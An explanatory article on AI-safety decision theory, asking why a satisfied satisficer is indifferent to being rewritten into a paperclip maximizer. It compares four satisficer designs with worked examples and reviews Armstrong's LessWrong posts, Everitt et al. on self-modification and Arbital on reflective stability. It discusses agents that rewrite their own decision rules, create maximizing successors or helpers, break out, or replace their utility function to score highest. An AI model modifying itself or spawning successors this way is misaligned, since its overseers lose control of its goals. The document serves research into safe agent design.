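# Indifference of a satisfied satisficer to being modified into a maximizer

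## Satisficers, maximizers and the choice to modify oneself

In decision theory and AI safety research, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any option it expects to be good enough, and a maximizer is an agent that always takes the option it expects to be best. Suppose a satisficer's job is to make paperclips, and nine is good enough. It has a machine that will very probably make ten, so it expects to meet its standard without doing anything unusual. It can also rewrite its own program, and one possible rewrite would turn it into a maximizer that makes as many paperclips as it can. Does anything in its design give it a reason to refuse that rewrite?

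A satisficer of the simplest kind, content with nine paperclips, would accept being modified into a maximizer and would equally accept going on as before. It has no use for a million paperclips, but it has no objection to them either.

### Utility, expected utility and the target

An agent's utility, written U, is the score it gives an outcome. For the paperclip agent, U is the number of clips made, so ten clips score 10. Since the agent rarely knows which outcome an option will bring, it usually scores options by expected utility, written E(U), which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A coin toss for ten clips or none has an expected utility of 5, even though neither outcome yields five clips.

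A maximizer chooses the option with the highest E(U). Unless stated otherwise, its utility has no upper limit. A satisficer has a target and accepts any option whose E(U) is at least that target. The target applies to the average number of clips, not the number that actually appear. A satisficer with a target of 9 would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of a hundred billion clips, because the average is 100.

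Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, introduced the word *satisficing* to economics in the 1950s. He used it for people and firms that search only until they find a good enough option, because finding the best one is impossible or would take too much time or money.

Some philosophers use "satisficer" in a stranger sense, for an agent that knowingly turns down a better option. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker supposes that the agent knows exactly what its options are and how they rank. Tucker's satisficer turns down the better option because it ultimately aims at the good enough. If it held back because, say, the better option would violate someone's rights, Tucker would instead classify it as an agent that wants the most but has a competing reason.

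Like Tucker's satisficer, the satisficer in AI safety may know that another option promises more. But Tucker's definition requires the agent to choose something less than the best, while the AI satisficer only has to choose something that reaches its target. This difference is the source of the problem, because the best option reaches the target if any option does.

### Self-modification as one more action

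A program with access to its own code can change it, and a robot could do the same by plugging itself into a terminal. Deciding whether to make such a change requires no special theory of personal identity, because the change can be modeled as part of an ordinary action, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) do in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At every step in their model, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which policy (the complete rule for choosing actions) it will follow from the next step on. It leaves itself unmodified by choosing the policy it already has. In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, and its behavior changes because its goal has changed.

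An agent choosing this way has to forecast what its successor will do and then score the forecast, and it can get either step wrong. Everitt and colleagues distinguish a realistic forecast, which accounts for the successor's new behavior, from an ignorant one, which assumes that the agent will keep following its present policy. An ignorant paperclip agent would expect the same ten clips after the rewrite as before it.

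An agent's view of a change to its utility function depends on which function it uses to score the future. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the top score. If the agent scores the future with the function it would have by then, the replacement gets the highest possible score. If it uses its current function, it takes into account that its successor would have no interest in winning at chess. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and evaluates them with its current utility function.

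This safeguard does nothing to stop the paperclip satisficer from becoming a maximizer, because the modification leaves its utility function unchanged. The satisficer and its maximizing successor both value outcomes by the number of paperclips, but they use different rules to choose actions. The maximizer is therefore an excellent successor by the satisficer's current utility function.

The theorems about goal preservation do not help either, since they are about maximizers. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result establishes only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas they prove that every optimal policy essentially does. The difference matters when several policies are equally good, because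 the existence of one that leaves the agent unmodified does not determine which one the agent will follow. Exact ties for best are rare for a maximizer, but a satisficer normally faces ties because its rule treats everything at or above the target alike. Proofs about optimal policies do not cover a satisficer, since it does not need to follow an optimal policy.

### The running example

The paperclip case can now have figures. The target is 9. If the agent stays as it is, it makes ten clips with probability 0.95 and none otherwise, so that

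E(U) = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

If it becomes a maximizer, it makes a million clips with probability 0.90 and none otherwise, so that

E(U) = 0.90 × 1,000,000 = 900,000.

The target and the ten clips come from *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper describes a satisficer that is content once it is 90% sure of having built ten paperclips. The other figures are illustrative, and their exact size matters little. The satisficer would find a rewrite worth 9.2 just as acceptable as one worth 900,000.

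A maximizer offered these two options would compare 9.5 with 900,000 and rewrite itself. The satisficer compares each value with 9, and both pass. Its own utility function ranks the second option enormously higher, but its decision rule does not use that ranking above the target. The agent is indifferent in the sense that its rule permits both options and does not select between them.

The example is set up so that becoming a maximizer doubles the chance of ending up with no clips, from 5% to 10% (perhaps because an agent that sets out to make a million paperclips provokes resistance). The satisficer disregards this added risk as long as the average stays at 9 or more. A capped-utility maximizer, whose utility stops rising at a fixed level, would take it into account.

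### When no option reaches the target

The definition so far covers only cases where some option is good enough. A working design must also specify what the agent does when none is. The two obvious choices are to do nothing or to take the best option available. With the second choice, the agent behaves as a maximizer below the target and as a satisficer above it. One commenter under Armstrong's 2011 post used "satisficer" in roughly this second sense, for an agent that maximizes until it meets some criterion and then stops.

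Suppose the machine wears out a little and the chance of ten clips falls to 0.85. Staying a satisficer now yields 8.5 expected clips, below the threshold of 9. The rewrite still yields 900,000, so it is the only acceptable option and the agent takes it, regardless of its fallback. Now suppose that wire is also scarce, so that even a maximizer could expect only 8.8 clips and neither option reaches 9. If the agent's fallback is to do nothing, it leaves both the machine and its own code alone. If it instead takes the best available option, it becomes a maximizer to gain 0.3 expected clips, and it remains one when more wire arrives.

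The agent is not indifferent in any of these variations. Indifference is specific to the satisfied satisficer, which expects to reach its target if it stays as it is. An unsatisfied satisficer may have a positive reason to change. This is a different danger, which a designer might reduce by setting the target low.

### Why safety researchers wanted satisficers

Interest in satisficers came from worry about maximizers. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out a well-known argument that advanced AI systems will behave like maximizers whether or not anyone intends it. On this argument, an agent that does not maximize expected utility will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Sophisticated systems are unlikely to be exploitable in this way, because that would interfere with acting competently, so they will probably act as if they maximize expected utility.

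If that is right, it is bad news, because designers can rarely write down exactly what they want and so write down a proxy for it. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, pictures an agent's possible policies ordered by their score on the proxy. Toward the high end, where an optimizer looks for its policy, the score becomes less and less correlated with what the designers value.

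Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, illustrated the aim with an instruction to paint all the cars on Earth pink. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment.) The difficulty is getting a powerful system to *just* paint the cars, without painting everything else in case some of it turns out to be a car, or building a second AI that paints the cars and then carries on. *Mild optimization*, a page from Arbital, the explanatory website where Yudkowsky published much of this work, describes the desired disposition as not being driven to improve the twentieth decimal place of a score. The page also gives an engineering reason for wanting this disposition, which is that any safety measure may contain a subtle flaw, such as a gap in a penalty on side effects, and an agent that optimizes less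 hard is less likely to get around the measure.

A satisficer seems to be the simplest agent with this disposition, and Armstrong's post begins by granting this. A maximizer would try to get as much utility as possible out of the universe, whereas a satisficer with a target of 9 can stop once it has probably made ten paperclips. It doesn't even need to keep recounting them, as an agent maximizing a bounded utility might. This is appealing, but the satisficer is only allowed to stop, not required to.

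### The discussion from 2011 to 2017

The title of Armstrong's post, published on the forum LessWrong on 21 October 2011, makes a stronger claim than indifference, namely that satisficers *want* to become maximizers. The post's argument is that this is an easy way for a self-improving agent to reach its target. A reader asked in the comments whether a satisficer that already expected enough, like the one in the running example, wouldn't be satisfied to remain one. Another cited a 2009 essay on a related problem. A satisficer can often reach its goal by building a maximizing helper agent, which may keep going after the satisficer is content.

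Armstrong returned to the subject in 2015. *Satisficer*, the LessWrong index of posts on the topic, lists four by him from 5 March to 14 April that year. The first is titled *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, and two of the others are about defining or creating a satisficer with better limits. His emphasis had moved from what a satisficer wants to the behaviour its definition leaves open.

Yudkowsky's Arbital pages supplied the vocabulary that most later writers use. Two relevant pages date from March 2016, the one on painting cars and *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, which covers properties that a self-modifying AI would choose to keep whichever version of them it started with. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* draws the central distinction. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent using it can approve a successor with the same rule, and reflectively stable if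 the agent approves *only* such successors. A paperclip maximizer is stable in its concern for paperclips because it tries to build only other paperclip maximizers. A satisficer is consistent because it will approve another satisficer, but it is not stable because it may also approve a maximizer whose results it expects to be good enough. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) applies the idea to language models and examines whether a system's alignment must be reflectively stable before people can safely delegate useful intellectual work to it.

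In April 2017 Armstrong published two more posts, this time about agents that do not turn into maximizers. *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* proposed what is in effect a band agent, which aims for an expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. *Agents that don't become maximisers* also identified a weakness in the older satisficer design, which allows an agent to ignore the extreme, fully optimized policy but does not prevent it from following one.

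The first of these posts also appears to contradict Yudkowsky. Armstrong writes that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent, since in some situations a satisficer will prefer becoming a maximizer to staying as it is. The disagreement mostly disappears when the agent's two conditions are considered separately. Armstrong is right about the satisficer with the worn machine, which cannot approve staying as it is because staying is worth only 8.5. With the good machine, staying is worth 9.5, so the satisficer can approve both itself and the maximizer, as Yudkowsky describes.

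## Which kinds of satisficer are indifferent

At least four designs are called "satisficers", and only the one in the running example permits both staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. That satisficer applies its target to an average. Many people who use the word picture an agent that applies the target to the clips actually produced, and such an agent responds differently to the offer of a rewrite.

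### The four designs

The expected-utility satisficer is the agent described so far. It accepts any option for which

E(U) ≥ 9.

In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong writes the same rule with a step function g, which is 0 when expected utility is below the target and 1 when it is at or above it. The agent maximizes g(E(U)), so every option that meets the target scores 1.

The capped-utility maximizer limits each outcome before it takes the average. It chooses the option with the highest

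E(min(U, 9)),

where min(U, 9) is the number of clips or 9, whichever is smaller. Four clips count as 4, while ten clips and a million clips both count as 9.

The order of capping and averaging matters most when a huge prize has a tiny probability. A commenter under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* imagined one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ clips. The expected number of clips is 10, so the expected-utility satisficer accepts the gamble. The capped-utility maximizer counts the prize as only 9 clips, so it values the gamble at almost nothing and would much rather make 9 clips. The commenter thought this behavior was closer to the intuitive idea of a satisficer.

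The probability maximizer chooses the option with the highest P(U ≥ 9), the probability of making at least nine clips. It prefers an even chance of nine clips to a certain eight, because eight misses the target, whereas the capped-utility maximizer takes the eight. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that the probability maximizer is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Its utility is 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is the probability of success.

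In *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) formalize Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing with a zero-or-one utility and check their proofs by computer. An option's expected utility is then 1 − F(x₀), where F(x₀) is the probability that the outcome is no higher than the aspiration level x₀.

The band agent, finally, has a ceiling as well as a floor. It accepts an option only if

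9 ≤ E(U) ≤ 11.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for agents of this type. The user specifies an "aspiration set" of acceptable expected totals, which can cover several quantities at once. In the paper's example, a shopper should buy a total of ten apples and oranges and pay at most one euro apiece. With a single quantity, the set is an interval such as 9 to 11.

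The algorithm works forward from the present state. The agent picks an action, possibly at random, and assigns each possible next state its own interval, chosen so that the average over those states stays inside the original interval. For instance, if a coin toss decides whether wire arrives, a paperclip agent could aim for 3 to 5 clips without wire and 15 to 17 with it, for an average of 9 to 11. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total ends up in the aspiration set if the agent could reach the set to begin with.

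### The same offer to all four

In the running example, staying a satisficer yields ten clips with probability 0.95, and becoming a maximizer yields a million with probability 0.90. The table shows each design's score for these two options and for a maximizer that succeeds with probability 0.99.

| Design | Staying | Maximizer succeeds with probability 0.90 | Response | Maximizer succeeds with probability 0.99 | Response |
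|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility satisficer: accept if E(U) ≥ 9 | 9.5 | 900,000 | Permits both | 990,000 | Permits both |
| Capped-utility maximizer: maximize E(min(U, 9)) | 8.55 | 8.10 | Stays | 8.91 | Becomes a maximizer |
| Probability maximizer: maximize P(U ≥ 9) | 0.95 | 0.90 | Stays | 0.99 | Becomes a maximizer |
| Band agent: keep E(U) between 9 and 11 | 9.5 | 900,000 | Stays | 990,000 | Stays |

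The capped-utility maximizer scores staying as it is at 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 and the rewrite at 0.90 × 9 = 8.10, so it stays. The rewrite lowers its score because it values a million clips no more than ten, and the rewrite adds to the risk of ending up with none. The probability maximizer stays for the same reason. The commenter who proposed the capped version expected something like this, arguing that an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition and that modest demands are more likely to succeed.

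This protection depends entirely on the risk. If the maximizer's chance of success rises to 0.99, perhaps because it guards its factory better than the satisficer guards its one machine, both agents prefer to become maximizers. They still have no use for the additional clips, but becoming a maximizer is now the more reliable way to get nine.

Let p be the maximizer's probability of success. The capped-utility maximizer and the probability maximizer stay as they are if p is below 0.95 and rewrite themselves if it is above, so they are indifferent only at exactly 0.95. The expected-utility satisficer compares p × 1,000,000 with 9, so it is indifferent whenever p is at least nine in a million. Even overestimating p by a factor of a hundred thousand could leave the result unchanged. The band agent permits the maximizer only if p is between nine and eleven in a million.

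Exact ties are easier to produce on paper than in practice. If staying and becoming a maximizer both guaranteed at least nine clips, the capped-utility maximizer would score each at 9 and the probability maximizer would score each at 1. In a model without any uncertainty, then, these two agents look just as indifferent as the expected-utility satisficer. (A program that rounded its scores would also have some ties, but only between options whose scores were already very close.)

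Another commenter in Armstrong's thread invented a game show that contains such a tie. A contestant named Sally, whose target is 9, gets eight paperclips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can turn down to get ten instead. Sally takes the first acceptable prize, so her expected utility is 8.5 if she stays as she is. A maximizer would turn down the nine and get ten, which raises the expected utility to 9.

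If Sally is an expected-utility satisficer, she has to become a maximizer to reach her target. If she is a band agent, she also has to become one, because 8.5 lies outside the band and 9 lies inside it. If she is a capped-utility maximizer, both options score 8.5, since ten clips count as nine. If she is a probability maximizer, both score one half. So the two designs that had a definite preference in the table are indifferent here, and the band agent, which had seemed safest, must make the change. Whether an agent is indifferent depends on its design, the odds and the other options available.

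The table is also artificial because it includes only one rewrite. A capped-utility maximizer with a free choice of successor would normally want a more reliable one that keeps the cap. An uncapped successor will accept gambles like the one with 10¹⁰¹ clips, which are nearly worthless by the capped agent's standard. The expected-utility satisficer doesn't object to such gambles as long as the average is high enough.

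### Bounds that never flatten out

A capped utility is one kind of bounded utility, and other kinds can behave differently. One commenter gave the example of an agent whose utility for n clips is n/(n + 1), which never exceeds 1 but rises with every additional clip. Ten clips give a utility of about 0.909, and a million give 0.999999.

With the original probabilities, staying is worth 0.95 × 0.909, or about 0.864, and becoming a maximizer is worth about 0.900. This agent therefore rewrites itself, even though doing so doubles its risk of getting nothing. In the same situation, the capped agent doesn't rewrite itself, because its utility is flat above nine. Someone replied suggesting the term "maximiser with cutoff" for the capped kind, to distinguish the two, and the commenter adopted it.

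A threshold that is only approximately flat has the same weakness. Li and colleagues allow "soft" thresholds, which are utilities within a small tolerance of the zero-or-one utility. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent could value no clips at 0, ten clips at 0.90 and a million at 0.99. An ordinary expected-utility calculation then gives 0.855 for staying and 0.891 for becoming a maximizer. Li and colleagues instead use a calculation that gives the same result for every utility within the tolerance, so in their framework staying would still come out ahead. That simplification may be reasonable for a consumer judging the quality of a product, but it is risky here because the small slope it removes is enough to reverse the decision.

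### Several targets at once

Another objection in the thread was that an agent may want enough of several things, and maximizing one could ruin its chances of getting the others. The objection holds for such agents. For example, an agent that wants an average of at least nine clips and at least nine staples would refuse to become a clip maximizer that melts down the staples.

The reply was that several targets reduce to one. A new utility can be defined as the smaller of two surpluses, clips over their target and staples over theirs, and the single target is for its expectation to be positive. The agent could then become a maximizer of this new utility.

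The reduction is not exact, because it again matters when the averaging happens. Suppose a coin toss yields either twenty clips and no staples or twenty staples and no clips. Both averages are 10 and meet their targets, yet the smaller surplus is −9 however the coin lands. The combined test is therefore stricter than the two separate ones. But anything that passes it also passes both of them, so a sufficiently successful maximizer of the combined utility is still acceptable to the original agent. Adding targets narrows the choice of maximizer but doesn't rule maximizers out. Dima and colleagues don't combine the quantities, and instead exclude very high expected totals by putting a ceiling on each.

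### Why a cap still rewards extreme effort

An agent can have no interest in exceeding its target and still put extreme effort into making sure it reaches it. *Mild optimization* illustrates this with an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car has been painted pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add nothing to its utility, but the AI still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing at least one pink car to a plan with a 0.999 probability.

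Further improvements are nearly always possible. The AI could apply another coat, install a camera to check the color, and build a second camera in case the first is faulty. According to the Arbital page, if for every plan there is a better one that uses one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), the agent will use all the energy it can reach. It might turn all reachable matter into pink cars if that made it very slightly more likely that at least one car was pink. The improvements become minute, but the utility function includes no penalty for the energy they take.

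Including costs would change this. A commenter under Armstrong's post claimed that "satisficer" in AI normally means an agent that maximizes its paperclips minus the cost of optimizing for them, and so stops when another step costs more than it gains. Such an agent could leave the car at 0.999. How much it optimized would depend on the costs its designers set, and it would have no reason to spare a resource whose cost they had set to zero.

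Penalizing excess does not remove the problem either. One reader proposed an agent that wants exactly nine clips and dislikes having more. It would refuse to make a million, but those who replied pointed out that it would use enormous resources to check that there were exactly nine, and that it would turn down a 90% chance of ten clips if it could have a 99.9999% chance of nine.

The two designs that test an average lack this motive. A reader of *Agents that don't become maximisers* worried that a band agent would gather resources without limit to raise its probability of staying in the band from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong answered that the band applies to expected utility, which already accounts for uncertainty. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1, a 90% chance of a utility of 1 falls inside it, and a little doubt about the sensors only lowers that chance to 89%, which is still inside. Similarly,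 if an expected-utility satisficer discovers that its machine works with probability 0.94 instead of 0.95, it expects 9.4 clips and doesn't need to do anything. It could still choose a plan with a success rate of 0.99999999, because that plan also meets its threshold.

### The dispute over where satisfaction belongs

A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that its conclusion followed trivially from a bad definition. A utility function is meant to include everything the agent prefers, the commenter said, so it has to include being satisfied at nine clips. Armstrong had instead given the satisficer a maximizer's utility function and added a separate rule about when to be content. The commenter compared this to modeling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and lives under the law, but can stop the law from applying to him whenever he wants.

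Armstrong replied that satisficing normally means being content with an option even though one might prefer a better one. In his model, the utility function represents what the agent would ideally like, and the target is what it will settle for. If satisfaction is built into the utility function, he said, the agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility. He called the remaining disagreement linguistic. The critic largely accepted this and agreed that, under either definition, satisficers are maximizers or quickly become them.

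Which agents to call satisficers is a matter of terminology that no fact about agents can settle, and writers who cite Simon still use the word differently. Li and colleagues put the aspiration level inside the utility function. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), which studies agents that learn by trial and error, describes satisficing as behavior organized around an aspiration level rather than an optimum, and rejects the view that it is merely a less demanding approximation to optimizing.

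But the designs themselves behave differently, and Armstrong conceded too little on this point. The formula the critic wrote down, min(E(U), 9), takes the expected number of clips and then caps it at 9. It describes an expected-utility satisficer that takes the best available option whenever nothing reaches the target. The critic noted that this agent would be indifferent between being a satisficer and being a maximizer, so the proposal removed only the *want* in Armstrong's title.

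This agent is also not a maximizer with a bounded utility. It rates nine clips for certain and eighteen clips for certain alike, because both reach the target. But if each prize is paid only if a fair coin lands heads, the averages are 4.5 and 9, and the agent prefers the toss for eighteen. An expected-utility maximizer that valued nine and eighteen clips equally would have to value the two tosses equally. So no utility function over outcomes, bounded or not, reproduces the agent's choices. Armstrong's description fits E(min(U, 9)), which was probably what the critic had in mind.

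The critic was right that a limit outside the utility function is unprotected, but the comparison with the honest man doesn't show that a satisfied satisficer will try to remove its limit. A man who maximizes money gains by switching off the law, and he decides based on what he gains. The satisfied satisficer gains nothing that counts under its decision rule, so it has no motive to remove its limit or to keep it.

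Satisfaction can also be built into an agent somewhere other than its utility function or a threshold for expected utility. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* examines a learning rule called RS, for an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs. RS values an action by multiplying its share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall relative to the satisfaction level. If the paperclip agent used this rule, staying would have a positive value, since it is familiar and runs half a clip above the target. A rewrite the agent had never tried would have a value of zero, because its share of trials is zero, so the agent would stay. With the worn machine, staying would have a negative value and the untried rewrite would rank higher. However, RS was designed for actions that an agent can sample many times, and becoming a maximizer is not one of them, because the successor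 decides what to try after the first trial.

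## Why a satisfied satisficer permits its own replacement

Here, an agent wants a modification if its decision rule accepts the modification and rejects staying unchanged, and doesn't mind the modification if the rule accepts both. Armstrong's 2011 title says that satisficers want to become maximizers, but his main argument shows only that they don't mind becoming maximizers.

### Armstrong's inequality

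The argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* rests on one inequality. In slightly simplified notation, it is

E(U, if agent A maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if agent A satisfices U).

The two sides describe the same agent in the same situation, with different decision rules. As a maximizer, the agent always takes the option with the highest expected utility. As a satisficer, it sometimes takes a lower one, so it can't get more utility on average. One reader objected that a satisficer might prefer safe strategies that a maximizer would pass over. Armstrong agreed but said this caution is why a satisficer is worse at maximizing expected utility.

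He allows one exception, for cases where other agents penalize A specifically for being a maximizer. Ordinary resistance doesn't qualify, because a maximizer that foresaw ruinous resistance could make ten clips instead. The penalty must come from someone who inspects the agent's code and reacts to its decision rule, whatever the agent does. Limited computing power is another complication. Arbital's page *Other-izing*, on the search for a better decision rule than maximizing or satisficing, points out that no realistic agent can compute the expected utility of every possible action. A real successor would therefore approximate a maximizer, and a bad approximation could do worse than the satisficer it replaced.

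To argue from the inequality that a satisficer would want to become a maximizer, Armstrong supposes that it has some strategy S for reaching its target. It could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving its successor to carry out S. If S is complicated and the rewrite is simple, he expects a self-improving satisficer to choose the rewrite because it is easier.

But the rule E(U) ≥ 9 doesn't include ease. A satisficer that has found S may simply carry it out. The simplicity of the rewrite could affect which acceptable option the agent takes, but that depends on how the agent breaks ties. The inequality between the two agents isn't a reason for the satisficer to want the rewrite either, since it compares them by expected utility, and the satisficer ignores differences above 9.

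The inequality does show that, exceptions aside, a satisfied satisficer can't find becoming a maximizer unacceptable. If staying a satisficer is worth at least 9, and becoming a maximizer is worth at least as much as staying, then becoming a maximizer is also worth at least 9. This result doesn't depend on the invented figures in the running example.

### Sally's game show

A reader of Armstrong's post asked why a satisficer would need to rewrite itself when it could just act like a maximizer whenever that was the best way to reach its target. A commenter called BruceyB answered with Sally's game show. Losing the toss pays eight clips, and winning lets her choose between nine and ten. Because she takes the first prize that meets her target of 9, she expects only 8.5 clips as a satisficer, against 9 as a maximizer. Sally does want to change, since only the rewrite brings her expected clips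 up to her target.

She runs into trouble because she applies the target afresh at each decision. Before the toss, she needs ten clips from winning to make up for the eight she might get from losing. Once she has won, she no longer has to count the losing outcome, so nine clips are enough. She can resolve beforehand to hold out for ten, but this has no effect unless it changes the rule she will use later.

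The rule permits a winning Sally to take either prize, and BruceyB adds the assumption that she takes the first acceptable one. The case doesn't depend much on this assumption, because if she takes the nine-clip prize with probability q after winning, her expected number of clips is 9 − q/2, which is below 9 for any q above zero. Another commenter objected that Sally would value the game at 9 from the start and be content, at least until she lost the toss, but this is true only if she is certain to refuse the nine-clip prize.

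Sally has to change, but becoming a maximizer is only one of several changes she could make. In a note added to his post, Armstrong described it as the only good strategy in her position. She could instead raise her target to 10. A satisficer with that target would turn down nine clips and take ten, which again gives an average of 9.

The discussion then turned to updateless decision theory, under which an agent decides at the beginning what it should do in every circumstance and doesn't reconsider as news comes in. An updateless Sally would choose the policy of holding out, worth 9, over the policy of taking nine, worth 8.5, and would stick to it without being rewritten. Armstrong concluded that an updateless satisficer would already behave like a maximizer, or would become one as a precaution if it couldn't calculate every policy beforehand.

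A further reply corrected him, pointing out that when several policies reach the target, an updateless satisficer can still choose any of them. Suppose the losing prize is nine clips instead of eight. Taking the nine after a win then gives an average of 9, and holding out gives 9.5. Both meet the updateless satisficer's target, but a maximizer has to hold out. So choosing policies in advance resolves Sally's conflict with her later self, but it doesn't give a satisfied satisficer any reason to refuse the rewrite.

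### The argument for permission

Sally and the satisficer with the worn machine both expect to miss their targets if they stay as they are. The case of an agent that expects to reach its target needs a separate argument. Arbital argues briefly that if an agent approves any policy worth at least some threshold, and expects a maximizing version of itself to be worth at least that much, it will approve becoming that version. For the paperclip agent, the full argument has four premises.

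1. The agent scores a modification by its present utility, which is the number of paperclips it expects to result.
2. It accepts any option whose expected utility is at least 9.
3. It expects to reach 9 if it stays as it is. (The figure is 9.5.)
4. It expects its maximizing successor to reach 9 as well. (The figure is 900,000.)

The agent therefore accepts either remaining a satisficer or becoming a maximizer. The argument also assumes that nothing outside these premises affects the decision, such as a preference the agent might have about its own code.

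The agent is free to choose between remaining a satisficer and becoming a maximizer only while both options meet its threshold. If it expected fewer than nine clips from its successor, it would have to remain a satisficer.

In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong traces the problem to the difference between "greater than" and "at least". A maximizer picks policy p over policy q when E(U) is greater under p. A satisficer passes both values through a step function g, which gives 1 to any value that meets the target, and may pick p when the result is at least as high as for q. If 900,000 and 9.5 both meet the target, for example, 900,000 > 9.5 becomes 1 ≥ 1. Because g never decreases, it can remove a difference between two policies but cannot reverse their order. A satisficer may therefore make any choice that a maximizer would make.

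The converse is false, because the satisficer may also choose 9.5 expected clips over 900,000, since both values become 1, and a maximizer may not. A maximizer would therefore refuse to become a satisficer again, as its expected clips would fall from 900,000 to 9.5. If the satisficer turns the rewrite down today, it will find it just as acceptable tomorrow, and accepting once is enough to make it a maximizer.

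### Consistency without stability

The satisficer is therefore reflectively consistent, because it can approve a successor with the same rule: a second satisficer is worth 9.5 clips. It is not reflectively stable, because it also approves the maximizer, and stability would require it to approve only successors with its own rule.

Yudkowsky also gives an informal test, under which an agent is stable in some respect if, thinking as it does now, it would find it unacceptable to think differently. The paperclip satisficer finds an option unacceptable only if its expected yield is fewer than 9 clips. It would therefore be stable only if it expected every agent with a different rule to produce fewer than 9, and it has no reason to expect that of a competent maximizer.

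Other decision rules can be unstable for a different reason. Arbital describes a "meliorizer", which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. A meliorizer can approve another meliorizer, so it is consistent. But it would accept the running example's rewrite if it considered it, because expected utility would rise from 9.5 to 900,000. That gain is its reason for giving up its rule, whereas a satisfied satisficer can do so without caring about the gain.

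Because a satisficer isn't stable, a designer's analysis of it may not apply to whatever it becomes. According to Arbital, this problem can arise without extensive self-modification, since an agent that leaves most of its code alone could still create a mechanism that doesn't satisfice, either inside itself or in its environment.

### Successors with other goals

A satisficer can permit a successor that doesn't care about paperclips, as long as the plan meets its target. Armstrong gave an example in 2015 of a satisficer whose target is an expected utility of only 0.5. Within the next minute it can press a button that makes one paperclip, which is more than enough. It could press the button as it is, become a paperclip maximizer that presses it, or rewrite itself as a machine dedicated to button-pressing. It could also break out, send a helper agent to turn the universe into cream cheese,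 and then press the button. The decision rule accepts all of these plans because each produces the paperclip.

Armstrong adds that, for any goal v, a maximizer of either v or its opposite will generally press the button. Suppose v is the number of staples in the world. A staple maximizer might leave the button alone because a paperclip uses up wire, and a staple minimizer would press it for the same reason. This is a rule of thumb, since a successor might serve its goal better by spending the minute on something else, but it suggests that many different agents could qualify.

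Pressing the button is enough to meet the satisficer's threshold, so it has no reason to replace itself. It has no reason not to either, because its present utility function counts only paperclips and it stops comparing plans once they meet the threshold. In the running example, it would accept being replaced by a staple maximizer that it expected to make ten paperclips before moving on to staples.

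Setting a low target as a precaution makes the agent less likely to want to change, but it also makes more successors acceptable, including ones that make very few paperclips and then pursue something else. With a target of 0.5, a successor with almost any goal is acceptable if it can be relied on to make a single paperclip.

### Three ways to score a successor

The premise that an agent scores modifications by its present utility function doesn't hold for every design. The ignorant and realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe do score them this way, and differ only in whether they foresee a successor's new behavior. Their "hedonistic" agent instead scores the future with whichever utility function it will have by then.

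Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each of the three agents, assuming the agent starts with an optimal policy. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns the top score is optimal. The ignorant agent may modify itself or not at any step. It expects to keep acting as before whatever successor it chooses, so changing only that choice doesn't change the policy's value. Such an agent could damage its own circuits without expecting any loss. The realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

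*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes these results by describing the ignorant agent's risk as arising "via indifference", but the satisfied satisficer's indifference has a different cause. The ignorant agent treats two successors alike because it wrongly forecasts the same result from both, so better forecasting would remove its indifference. The satisficer already forecasts correctly, expecting 9.5 clips from one successor and 900,000 from the other, and still treats them alike.

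Everitt and colleagues study optimizers, but a satisficer could use any of the three methods. The table gives each method's scores for two successors. The first is the usual paperclip maximizer. The second makes no clips, and its utility function always returns a million.

| Method of scoring | Paperclip maximizer | Agent with a permanent score of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9.5 | 1,000,000 |
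| Ignorant | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Realistic | 900,000 | 0 |

All three satisficers accept the paperclip maximizer. The hedonistic one scores it at 9.5 because the utility function stays the same and because, in the main definition from Everitt and colleagues, this agent assumes that its behavior won't change. Only the realistic satisficer rejects the successor that makes no clips. So the premise about present utility limits which other successors the agent accepts, but the agent could permit the change to a maximizer even without that premise.

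The proof about realistic agents fails for a satisficer at one step. If an agent chose a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation, its expected utility would be lower, because every observation has some chance of occurring. An optimal agent would therefore choose differently, but a satisficer can accept the loss as long as its expected utility still meets its threshold. It exceeds that threshold by half a clip if it stays as it is and by 899,991 clips if it becomes a maximizer.

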